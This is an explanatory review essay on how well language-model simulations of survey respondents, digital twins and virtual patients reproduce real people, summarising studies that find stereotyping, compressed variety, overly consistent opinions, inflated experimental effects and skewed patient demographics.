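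Suchecki and Florès found another cause, which was that the models relied most on whichever persona attribute was closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in real people's. Withholding the most influential attribute for each question didn't solve this, because the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed only about half of the variation that the persona explained.

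The errors could mislead a company or campaign that uses a simulation to choose its audience. Chen and colleagues checked which group appeared most extreme on each question, and Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong one in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. Some of those mistakes would matter little because the real groups barely differed. A more serious error is to show a large division where little or none exists. In 28% of the international cases, real groups differed by no more than 10 points and simulated groups by at least 25. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education made a difference of less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points in the simulation.

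A much simpler method predicted individuals' answers at least as well. Chen and colleagues used half of the real data to build a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table matched 59% of the American answers, the same share as the best language model. On the international survey, it matched 39%, while the models matched between 17% and 28%. However, the table needs real survey data, and a company buying simulated respondents may have none on its question.

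### Republicans, Black adults and rare combinations

The Pew Research Center compared the answers of simulated respondents, or "digital twins", with results from its own style of high-quality polling. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew doesn't sell a competing product, but its reputation rests on interviewing real people.

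Stereotyping could plausibly explain why Pew's errors were especially large for Black adults. Most Black voters choose Democrats, and a model that treats this tendency as a rule will overstate it. Consistent with this, the simulation in Verasight's first test overstated Black adults' disapproval of Trump. The large errors for Republicans may come from the liberal leanings that Santurkar and colleagues found in earlier post-trained models.

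Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in a preliminary draft titled *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared a wide range of models with more than 17,000 participants in a 2021 survey of American political opinion, using 30 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and trade. In every model, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. With GPT-5 mini it was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and with Gemini 3 Flash it was 33 and 20. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they accurately used other characteristics.

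This should make simulations less accurate for people whose characteristics predict opposing views, such as Black Republicans. Companies often promote simulation as a way to reach such groups, because ordinary polls include too few of them. Shor and colleagues conclude that simulations perform substantially worse for rare groups, but their figures for Black Republicans are more mixed. With GPT-3.5, the median error was 27 points, slightly below the 29 points for all Republicans. But the simulated majority appears to have matched the real majority on only half the issues, compared with 80% for Republicans overall.

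Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. An error of 27 points leaves a majority intact when 90% of a group agrees, but reverses it when 55% does. With only 121 people and one old model, the comparison is weak evidence about how current models handle rare combinations. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) provide some broader support in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They gave two openly available models detailed personas based on American participants in the World Values Survey. The personas hardly changed most answers and did not clearly improve overall accuracy, and the distortions fell disproportionately on a few questions and on underrepresented groups.

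### When a model writes the personas

All these studies took their personas from real people. Many commercial and research projects instead ask a language model to invent them, which is cheaper and avoids the privacy problems of using real records. A model can turn "a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas" into a page about her job, family, habits and politics. The longer description reads more like a person, but the model made up the added details, and any stereotype in them becomes part of the prompt.

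In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a million personas and six models. Each persona started as a combination of age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. In one version, a model then added facts such as income and occupation. In another, it added subjective traits such as political views and leisure interests. In the most detailed version, it wrote a free-form description. The researchers asked simulated voters in each state to choose a presidential candidate and compared the results with the real 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections.

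Personas built from census facts alone came closest to the real election results. As the model added more detail, the simulated electorate moved to the left. With Llama 3.1 70B and the free descriptions, the Democrats won every state in 2024. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, although the results of those elections were very probably in the training text. With more detail, the personas also preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, liberal arts degrees to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to check these last preferences against, but a car maker or film studio that used them would be relying on the model's idea of a pleasant person.

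This may be because the descriptions became more positive as they grew longer. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship or difficulty. The model may then have given these personas the political answers it associates with people who have a warm outlook and strong community ties. Invented detail made these simulations worse, but this does not show that detail from a real person's own answers would do the same.

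Models can also stereotype minorities when they invent personas, before anyone asks those personas a question. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Rajtmajer and Wilson, compared 1,512 personas by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written descriptions. The models overemphasised race and used too much culturally coded language. They are newer than the models Wang and colleagues tested, so the tendency persisted across at least one generation. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, 2026) examined personas that models wrote to fit personality scores. When asked for the highest scores on psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with hostility and impulsiveness, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ personas.

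### Opinions that fit together too well

A stereotype connects a person's group to an opinion. It also connects one opinion to another. Suppose a population has two equal groups that lean in the same direction on two questions, and that within each group the answers to the two questions are unrelated. If group membership explains a share *a* of the variation on the first question and *b* on the second, the correlation between the two answers is

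*r* = √*a* × √*b*.

When group membership explains 10% of the variance in each of two opinions, the correlation between them is 0.10, and one opinion is a poor predictor of the other. When it explains 65% of each, the correlation is 0.65. The simulated population then appears to hold a coherent ideology, even though nothing has changed in how any individual reasons.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested for this by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, political scientists' term for how far some of a person's opinions limit what the others are likely to be. One measure is the share of variation in the answers captured by the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of answers that captures the most. If every pair of opinions had a correlation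 of *r*, that share would be (1 + 51*r*)/52, or about 12% for a correlation of 0.1 and about 31% for 0.3. A second measure summarises how well all the opinions predict one another.

The simulated people showed substantially higher constraint than real ones. Barrie and Cerina then removed the part of the correlations between opinions that persona traits could explain. Constraint fell far more in the models than among people, as would be expected if stereotyping causes much of the excess. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and lacked smaller, secondary patterns. These patterns partly reflect people who don't fit the main divide, such as someone who holds conservative views on most subjects but a liberal view on one.

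Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss in Europe. They calculated how many separate dimensions there effectively were in the answers to their 15 questions. The measure would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and equally varied, and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. Real people's answers had 9.7 dimensions, Gemini's had 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's had 5.3.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs are only weakly connected to one another, and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among the politically engaged. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses this argument to interpret the excess correlation in simulations. People who write about politics online are probably more engaged than average, so a model trained on their text might learn an activist's belief system and apply it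 to everyone. Barrie and Cerina's comparison can't distinguish this cause from others.

When software draws each answer separately, opinions are too loosely connected among simulated people who share a persona, yet they still go together too neatly across people with different personas. A simulation can therefore exaggerate the link between party and views on crime while failing to capture the real reasons why two Republicans of the same age and income disagree.

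Consistent answers can also make political parties look further apart than they are. Shor and colleagues combined each person's answers on all 30 issues into one position on a left-right scale, where someone who gives conservative answers to every question is placed further right than someone who gives a mixture. By their estimates, simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones in 26 of the 27 models, and nearly twice as far apart in GPT-5 mini. A campaign that studied these simulated voters would find few worth trying to persuade.

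### The wrong connections

Simulations can also get the structure of opinion wrong in ways other than making it too consistent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, simulated 9,249 participants in a 2012 American survey of arts audiences and asked the simulated participants whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. The personas included age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Three models each answered many times for every participant, producing more than half a million sets of tastes.

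| Share who like it | Real people | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| Jazz | 28% | 65% | 57% | 32% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Average over all 17 genres | 24% | 46% | 46% | 40% |

Real participants liked about four of the 17 genres, while simulated ones liked seven or eight. Simulated tastes were slightly further from the real ones for White, richer and more educated participants, and for women, so the errors were not simply worse for groups that write less of the text on the internet. This is an exception to the pattern in political surveys, so it is not safe to assume that a model will always simulate the same groups badly.

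On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strength of the connections between tastes was 0.25 in the simulations and 0.26 among real people. But the models connected the wrong genres. Across all 136 pairs, the simulated and real strengths had a correlation of only 0.06. The connection between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among real listeners and 0.61 in the simulations, while the one between blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 to 0.04. Some of that fall occurred because too many simulated people liked classic rock. When almost everyone likes a genre, you can't learn much about a person's other tastes from the fact that they like it.

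Stereotypes about gender were much stronger in the simulations. Among real participants with otherwise similar characteristics, women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, but in the simulations the difference was about 56 points. Real women were also somewhat more likely than men to enjoy country music, contrary to the stereotype, and the models almost eliminated that difference. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of error with class. Income had little to do with musical taste in the 2012 survey, but richer personas were much more likely to enjoy classical music and jazz, as one might have expected in the mid-twentieth century.

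Simulations that misrepresent how opinions are connected can mislead researchers about causes as well as about people. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used profiles from three online surveys to simulate who believes false news and who shares it. The simulated answers captured the broad distribution of real answers and correlated modestly with individual ones, but they overstated the connection between believing a claim and sharing it. Statistical models also explained far more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones.

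The simulations gave too much weight to people's attitudes and behaviour and almost none to their personal networks, which did matter among the real participants. Choi and colleagues examined training data and the models' written reasoning, and they attribute the distortions to how models represent ideas related to misinformation. A researcher who used these simulations to plan a campaign against false news would probably expect too much from correcting beliefs and have little reason to look at whom people talk to.

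## Whether detailed information about real individuals fixes the problem

A digital twin should do better than a simulation built from a short list of traits, because the model can be given hundreds of the person's own answers or the transcript of a long interview. The two largest tests seem to disagree. In one, simulations given 500 answers per person were hardly more accurate than those given basic demographics. In the other, adding interviews and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between a demographic simulation and test-retest agreement, the rate at which people give the same answer when asked again.

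### Twins built from 500 answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. In spring 2025, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, political donations and sharing news. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person. They had publicly listed all 164 outcomes before collecting the data.

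They scored accuracy as one minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation in the table instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
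|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Even random answers earn an accuracy score of 0.629. Most of the accuracy above that came from predicting how people answer in general, and the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The correlation improved with more information, but 0.20 is weak. It means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers on a typical question.

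### Better rankings without better predictions

Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation gives 3 for both, so each answer is one point off. Their twins give 3 and 5, which are also one point off but in the right order. On the actual question, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

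There is also a more general reason. Measure answers in units of the human standard deviation. If *s* is the standard deviation of the twins' answers, *r* is their correlation with the real ones and *b* is the error in their average, the average squared error is

*b*² + 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*.

A simulation that gives everyone the same answer has *s* = 0 and an error of *b*² + 1. Twins with the same average have a smaller error only if *s* is less than 2*r*. At a correlation of 0.20, twins with more than 40% of the human spread have larger squared errors than a single answer for everyone. Twins with the full human spread would need a correlation above 0.5 to do better than the single answer. Until twins capture much more about individuals, making them as varied as real people will make individual predictions worse.

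So a company might use such twins to rank customers roughly by how much they will like a product, but it would learn very little about what any particular customer will say.

### Five distortions

The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from the person's answer, but only 17.5% away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave when given no information about the person. It was 13% away from the demographic simulation's answer, which the researchers count as stereotyping.

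These distances somewhat overstate the problem. Two answers from the same model share its assumptions, while a person's real answer is partly random, so even a well-informed twin could be closer to the demographic simulation than to the person. The nearly identical accuracy scores are better evidence that the extra answers helped little.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance (representation bias). Compared with the real participants' answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and less concern about online targeting. Peng and colleagues call these differences ideological biases. A company that surveyed twins about its own hiring software would probably overestimate how acceptable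 real people find it.

The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning simulated people are better informed and more logical than real ones. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular.

Well-known experiments were an exception. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the model's training text. If so, a twin may reproduce a famous finding only because the finding was in that text.

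### Was the model or the information at fault?

Better models didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the same dataset. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. A summary about a tenth of the length worked roughly as well as the full answers.

They then gave the same 500 answers to a conventional statistical model, which could also learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even when it learned from 650 participants, its correlation was still below 0.29. The earlier answers therefore seem to have contained limited information about the new ones, and a better simulator might not have predicted them much more accurately.

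The comparison also shows an advantage of the twins, which could predict responses to a new question before anyone had answered it. The statistical model needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy.

### Twins built from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed an existing script of questions about a person's life story and views on social issues, and added its own follow-up questions. The researchers first built their simulations with GPT-4o, then rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5 for the November 2026 version.

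Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Unlike Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues counted an answer to the General Social Survey as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Information given to the model | Exact matches |
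|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scored 59.3%, so demographics and self-written paragraphs barely helped to tell individuals apart. Interviews worked best for facts about people's background, work and religion, and survey answers worked best for most attitudes, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone. The content of the interviews mattered more than the wording, since a bullet-point summary kept 91% of the interview's advantage over demographics. A random fifth of the transcript kept 74%.

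The richer information also made accuracy more even between groups. The gap between the education groups with the highest and lowest accuracy fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The equivalent gap in the consistency of people's own answers was 3.5 points. The education and income groups that the simulations predicted least accurately were also the ones whose answers changed most over two weeks. Some of the representation bias that Peng and colleagues found may therefore come from less stable answers, which no simulation could predict.

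### Eight distortions, before and after

Park and colleagues then measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported, across the whole sample. The first six concern the General Social Survey:

- **Error in averages** is the distance between the simulated and real average answers, in human standard deviations.
- **Spread** is the ratio used to measure variance compression.
- **Distance between distributions** is the distance that Santurkar and colleagues used, counted in steps along the answer scale.
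- **Links between opinions** is the average correlation between pairs of answers, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.
- **Main dimension** is the share of all variation that the first principal component captures.
- **Link to ideology** is the average correlation between an attitude and the person's place on the left-right scale, again ignoring the sign.

Effect size compares experimental effects in the simulation with those in people. Hyper-rationality measures how far average choices in the games move towards the choice that earns the player the most.

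| Measure | People | Demographics | Interview and survey | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in averages | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Spread | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Distance between distributions | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Links between opinions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Main dimension | 14% | 43% | 24% | 21% |
| Link to ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Effect size | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
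| Hyper-rationality | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

Giving the model both interview and survey data closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people. It reduced seven distortions by 46% to 64% but eliminated none of them, and it left hyper-rationality unchanged.

Some of the remaining distortion would occur with any good predictor. Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers, and its predictions had 85% of the human spread, about the same as the twins' 87%. But links between opinions were 1.45 times as strong in the statistical model's predictions as among people, and 1.74 times as strong among the twins, so prediction alone does not explain all of the twins' excess consistency.

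The last column describes Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2% of answers and closed a median of 69.3% of the gap. When trained the same way with only demographics, it matched 62.2% of answers and closed 28% of the gap, so most of the benefit came from knowing more about each person. But the method needs other participants' real answers to the same question the simulation is supposed to predict.

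Newer models don't necessarily simulate more varied people. When given only demographics, GPT-4o produced answers with 94% of the human spread, while Opus 5.5's had 70%, although Opus was about four points more accurate. Adding interviews and surveys didn't increase GPT-4o's spread. Some of GPT-4o's variety was probably noise, because its interview simulations gave the same answer twice only 79% of the time, compared with 96% for Opus.

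### Exaggerated experimental effects

Researchers usually report the size of an experimental effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation within them. A simulation can inflate *d* by making the difference too large or the spread too small. In the twins built from interviews and surveys, the smaller spread accounted for 37% of the inflation (on a logarithmic scale) and larger differences for the rest.

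One experiment tested whether power makes people less trusting. Participants imagined being a typist with a strong or weak bargaining position and decided whether to offer a new client a free sample. The effect was 0.33 among real participants and 1.62 among the twins. In the demographic simulation, all 513 people in one condition made the same choice, while only one of the 539 in the other condition made that choice.

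Such errors can mislead anyone who plans a study with simulated data. Larger effects take fewer people to detect, so a study based on the twins' effect would need only eight people in each condition, while detecting the real effect takes 145. A researcher who recruited eight would almost certainly miss it.

The twins ranked the five experiments by strength of effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are very few. They were much less reliable at predicting who responds to a treatment. Park and colleagues checked 30 differences between subgroups, such as men and women or Democrats and Republicans. The twins showed 12 clear differences, 11 of which did not appear among the participants.

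The fine-tuned model's median ratio of 1.0 overstates its accuracy on individual experiments. The model doubled the effect in one experiment and missed it entirely in another, even though it had trained on other people's answers to the same experiments.

### Choices about money

Detailed information failed most clearly in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and their twins' choices averaged only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

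"Hyper-rationality" may be the wrong name for what happened. In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, and a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Real people contributed 74% and the twins 56%. This one difference accounts for about 0.036 of the twins' total score of 0.043.

In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. Partners returned enough that sending everything would have earned the most, but the twins sent 52% while real people sent 68%. The twins were less rational than people here, a kind of error the measure doesn't count. When given no information about anyone, Opus 5.5 sent and contributed 50%, so the twins seem to have stayed close to the model's default of splitting the money in half.

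The fine-tuned model got a similar score for a different reason. It sent 90% in the trust game and made the same choices for nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues' examples of perfect knowledge and missing biases fit the term much better.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the questions they asked. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers about politics, religion, family and work from other answers and stories about the same subjects. Peng and colleagues used personality tests, reasoning problems and economic preferences to predict reactions to new material, such as articles or job advertisements. The games support this explanation, because the same model with the same interviews predicted General Social Survey answers well but choices about money badly.

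Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a smaller test with similar results. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The best model inferred 77.6% of their current beliefs correctly, but no model correctly predicted more than 68.6% of their answers in a new hypothetical situation. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. Models did much better with an interview than without one, but longer interviews didn't reliably improve the predictions about new situations. One model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interviews got longer.

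Peng and colleagues criticised the earlier version of Park's study because outsiders could not tell how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 near-duplicates from the test. For the remaining 150 questions, interviewees had stated the answer about one time in ten and given a basis for inferring it about four times in ten.

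The survey answers overlapped more. For example, when the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it had access to that person's view of sex between young teenagers. A twin is meant to use related answers, but the results then apply to clients whose questions resemble ones the person has already answered. A company with a new product may have no such answers to use.

The studies also measure correlation differently. Park and colleagues' main personality result correlates each person's five trait scores with their twin's five scores. A twin can do well on this measure just by reproducing which traits are usually high. The interview twins' correlation was 0.83. When the researchers instead tested whether people with higher scores on a trait had twins with higher scores on it, as Peng and colleagues do, the correlation was 0.56.

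On survey questions with ordered answers, the twins built from interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.64 across people, which is still far above 0.20. The type of correlation used there tends to be higher than the ordinary kind, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

The choice of model had the least effect on accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 in Park's study raised accuracy by about four points for nearly every kind of input. The advantage of interviews and surveys over demographics barely changed, so that advantage did not depend on using a 2026 model.

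### Commercial ties and access to the data

Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who co-wrote the more favourable study, also co-founded Simile, the startup whose twins CVS Health has used. Their co-author Robb Willer holds equity in Simile, and another co-author, Jonne Kamphorst, co-founded Prior Foundry, which also simulates populations. The researchers disclose that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came before both companies were founded, and that the revisions came after. The original preregistration did not cover the combined interview and survey twins, the fine-tuned models or the eight distortion measures.

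This is a good reason to want an independent repeat, but the study doesn't seem promotional. It reports the failures in the games and the inflated effects in detail, and the researchers explicitly stop short of recommending that simulations replace people. They have published their code, and academics can apply for the survey responses. They haven't released the interviews, which contain sensitive life stories, so nobody outside the team can rebuild the interview twins. Peng and colleagues have made their dataset and code public. Several of them had helped create Twin-2K-500, so the poor results didn't make their own dataset look good.

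### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight's June 2026 test shows how much the choice of question matters for polls. Morris and colleagues built its "digital twins" from 1,000 census records. They used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 survey interviews, to give each record a plausible party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of personal finances and main source of news. The twins were therefore not simulations of identified people based on their own answers.

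The error was 1.8 percentage points on which party people would support for Congress, about the same as on approval of Trump. It rose to 10.1 points on voting for a candidate from a new party, 11.0 on a choice between taxes and spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about American strikes in Venezuela, which took place after the model's training. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding recent news to the prompt made most answers worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the same figures.

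The simulation did worst on party groups, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Each party came out too close to an even split, possibly because of how Verasight built its twins. Verasight used separate statistical models to estimate each record's party and past vote from demographics and location. If it also drew the two estimates separately, too many simulated Democrats would have voted for Trump and too many simulated Republicans against him, pulling both groups towards the middle. Morris and colleagues did not see this pull among Black adults, young people or graduates, whose race, age and education came directly from the census.

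Simulated polls do best on the questions that pollsters ask most often, so good answers usually exist already. Park and colleagues compared their twins with the 2022 General Social Survey, which was public before the study began. The survey's overall results were closer to their participants' answers than the results of any simulation, including the twins given both the interviews and the surveys.

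## Simulated patients, pupils and historical figures in teaching

Teachers rarely have an interview transcript from which to build a simulated patient. They usually give the model a one-line description, such as a case of sarcoidosis or a client with mild depression, and the model makes up the rest. Most simulated people in classrooms therefore resemble short personas more than digital twins. Medical education uses them heavily. In *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* (2026), a review of work since 2022, more than half of the studies concerned virtual patients.

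### Written cases

Medical students learn diagnosis partly from short written cases that describe a patient's age, sex, race, history and symptoms. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases for each of 18 diagnoses and compared the patients' demographics with American prevalence data. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people and in women. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 sarcoidosis cases and a Black woman in 810. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender was given, 97% were women. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

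Any one of these cases would be good teaching material, but a collection of dozens would have little variety because each request returns something close to the model's typical patient. Simulated polls lose minority answers in much the same way.

A model can also misrepresent patients when there is no real majority to exaggerate. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, found that 90% of GPT-4's simulated heart failure patients and 88% of its patients with high blood pressure were men. In reality about half are, so the model seems to have treated a man as the default heart patient. GPT-4o did somewhat better. It overrepresented men in 11 of 15 heart conditions, by an average of 19 percentage points, and women in the other four.

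Defaults are even more obvious when the teacher doesn't specify who the patients should be. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2025) used two small OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each. Judging by first names, one model's patients were 93% male. They were all between 25 and 56, they had nine full names among them, and 186 were called John. The default depends on the subject. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (2025), all 40 patients in a set of simulated plastic surgery consultations were women.

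Later models have not reliably fixed this. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated Zack's test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Across the 18 diagnoses, the median excess of Black patients was 44 percentage points with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model justified its choice of patient by writing that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but never used a figure. Such reasoning could lead a model to choose that group almost every time, even if the disease is only somewhat more common in it. Both models date from early 2025, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

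### How a skewed set of cases could teach a wrong base rate

The base rate of a disease is how common it is in a population before anyone considers a patient's symptoms. In an invented example, a city has 20,000 people in group A and 80,000 in group B. A disease affects 100 residents, 40 in A and 60 in B. A student knows the overall rate, but learns who gets the disease from 100 generated cases, of which 97 describe people in A.

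| | Reality | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in group A, per 100,000 people | 200 | 485 |
| Risk in group B, per 100,000 people | 75 | 4 |
| Risk in A divided by risk in B | 2.7 | 129 |
| Chance that a patient in A with typical symptoms has the disease | 50% | 71% |
| Chance that a patient in B with typical symptoms has the disease | 27% | 2% |

The last two rows assume that the symptoms are 500 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Multiplying the odds of having the disease by 500 gives the odds for someone with the symptoms. The student is right that group A is at higher risk, but would probably not test a patient from group B, even though most people with the disease are in group B.

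Real students also have lectures, textbooks and hospital placements, so the effect of the cases alone should be smaller than this.

### Patients with every symptom

A set of simulated patients can have the right mix of ages and races and still be too alike in their illness. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested this by having 17 models complete psychiatric questionnaires as patients. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 15 can come from having five symptoms nearly every day and four not at all, or from having all nine at a milder level. Real patients vary between such patterns, but the simulated ones mostly had all nine symptoms at a milder level.

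The researchers compared simulated patients only with real people who had the same total score. Among those with totals from 15 to 24, two real people differed 3 to 8.6 times as much as two patients simulated by the same model. The models answered "not at all" at most 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people.

A short formula helps to explain why. Entropy, written *H*, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a simulated patient,

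*H*(all answers) ≤ *H*(persona) + sum of *H*(each answer, given the persona).

A persona that names one of four levels of severity adds at most two bits of information. Any further variety has to come from randomness in individual answers, and post-trained models produce little of it. The models also overstated severity. For patients described as mildly depressed, their median total score was 12, which is in the range for moderate depression.

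A trainee who practised on these patients might conclude that someone who sleeps and eats normally can't be depressed. They would also get little practice at ruling out symptoms, because the patients would nearly always say yes when asked about one.

People are better at this kind of imitation, even when they are lying. The researchers used data from an earlier experiment in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured in order to claim money off their tuition fees. On a trauma questionnaire, these students answered "not at all" about 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the figure was at most 37%. The human sample is small, but the result suggests that actors playing patients may not have the same fault.

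Teachers are unlikely to notice the problem by reading cases individually. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models complete a shorter version of the questionnaire for 120 demographic descriptions. A diagnosis of depression requires either low mood or loss of interest, and 97% of the simulated patients with high scores met this requirement. Yet every group that Keough could compare with national data averaged 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, on a scale that ends at 24. Using more recent national data reduced these gaps by about a point but closed none of them.

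Educators usually have experts check generated cases, which can miss bias. An expert can spot a wrong drug dose in a single case, but has to look across many cases to see that all the patients are men. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies, of which 56 used expert review and only four tested statistically for bias. Most of those 56 used ten experts or fewer.

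### Talking to a virtual patient

Students also practise interviewing patients, which depends on how the patient talks as well as on the facts of the case. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 21 practice interviews about breathing problems, with a person playing the patient. They gave ten models the same patient details and doctor's questions, then compared the replies.

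The models mostly conveyed similar medical information, but all of them stayed closer to the doctor's question than the human players did. They also used fewer hesitations and fillers such as "um", and expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. A student might conclude that patients answer exactly what a doctor asks, and might get less practice at following up vague or wandering replies. But the human players were also acting, so the comparison can't show how far either group was from real patients.

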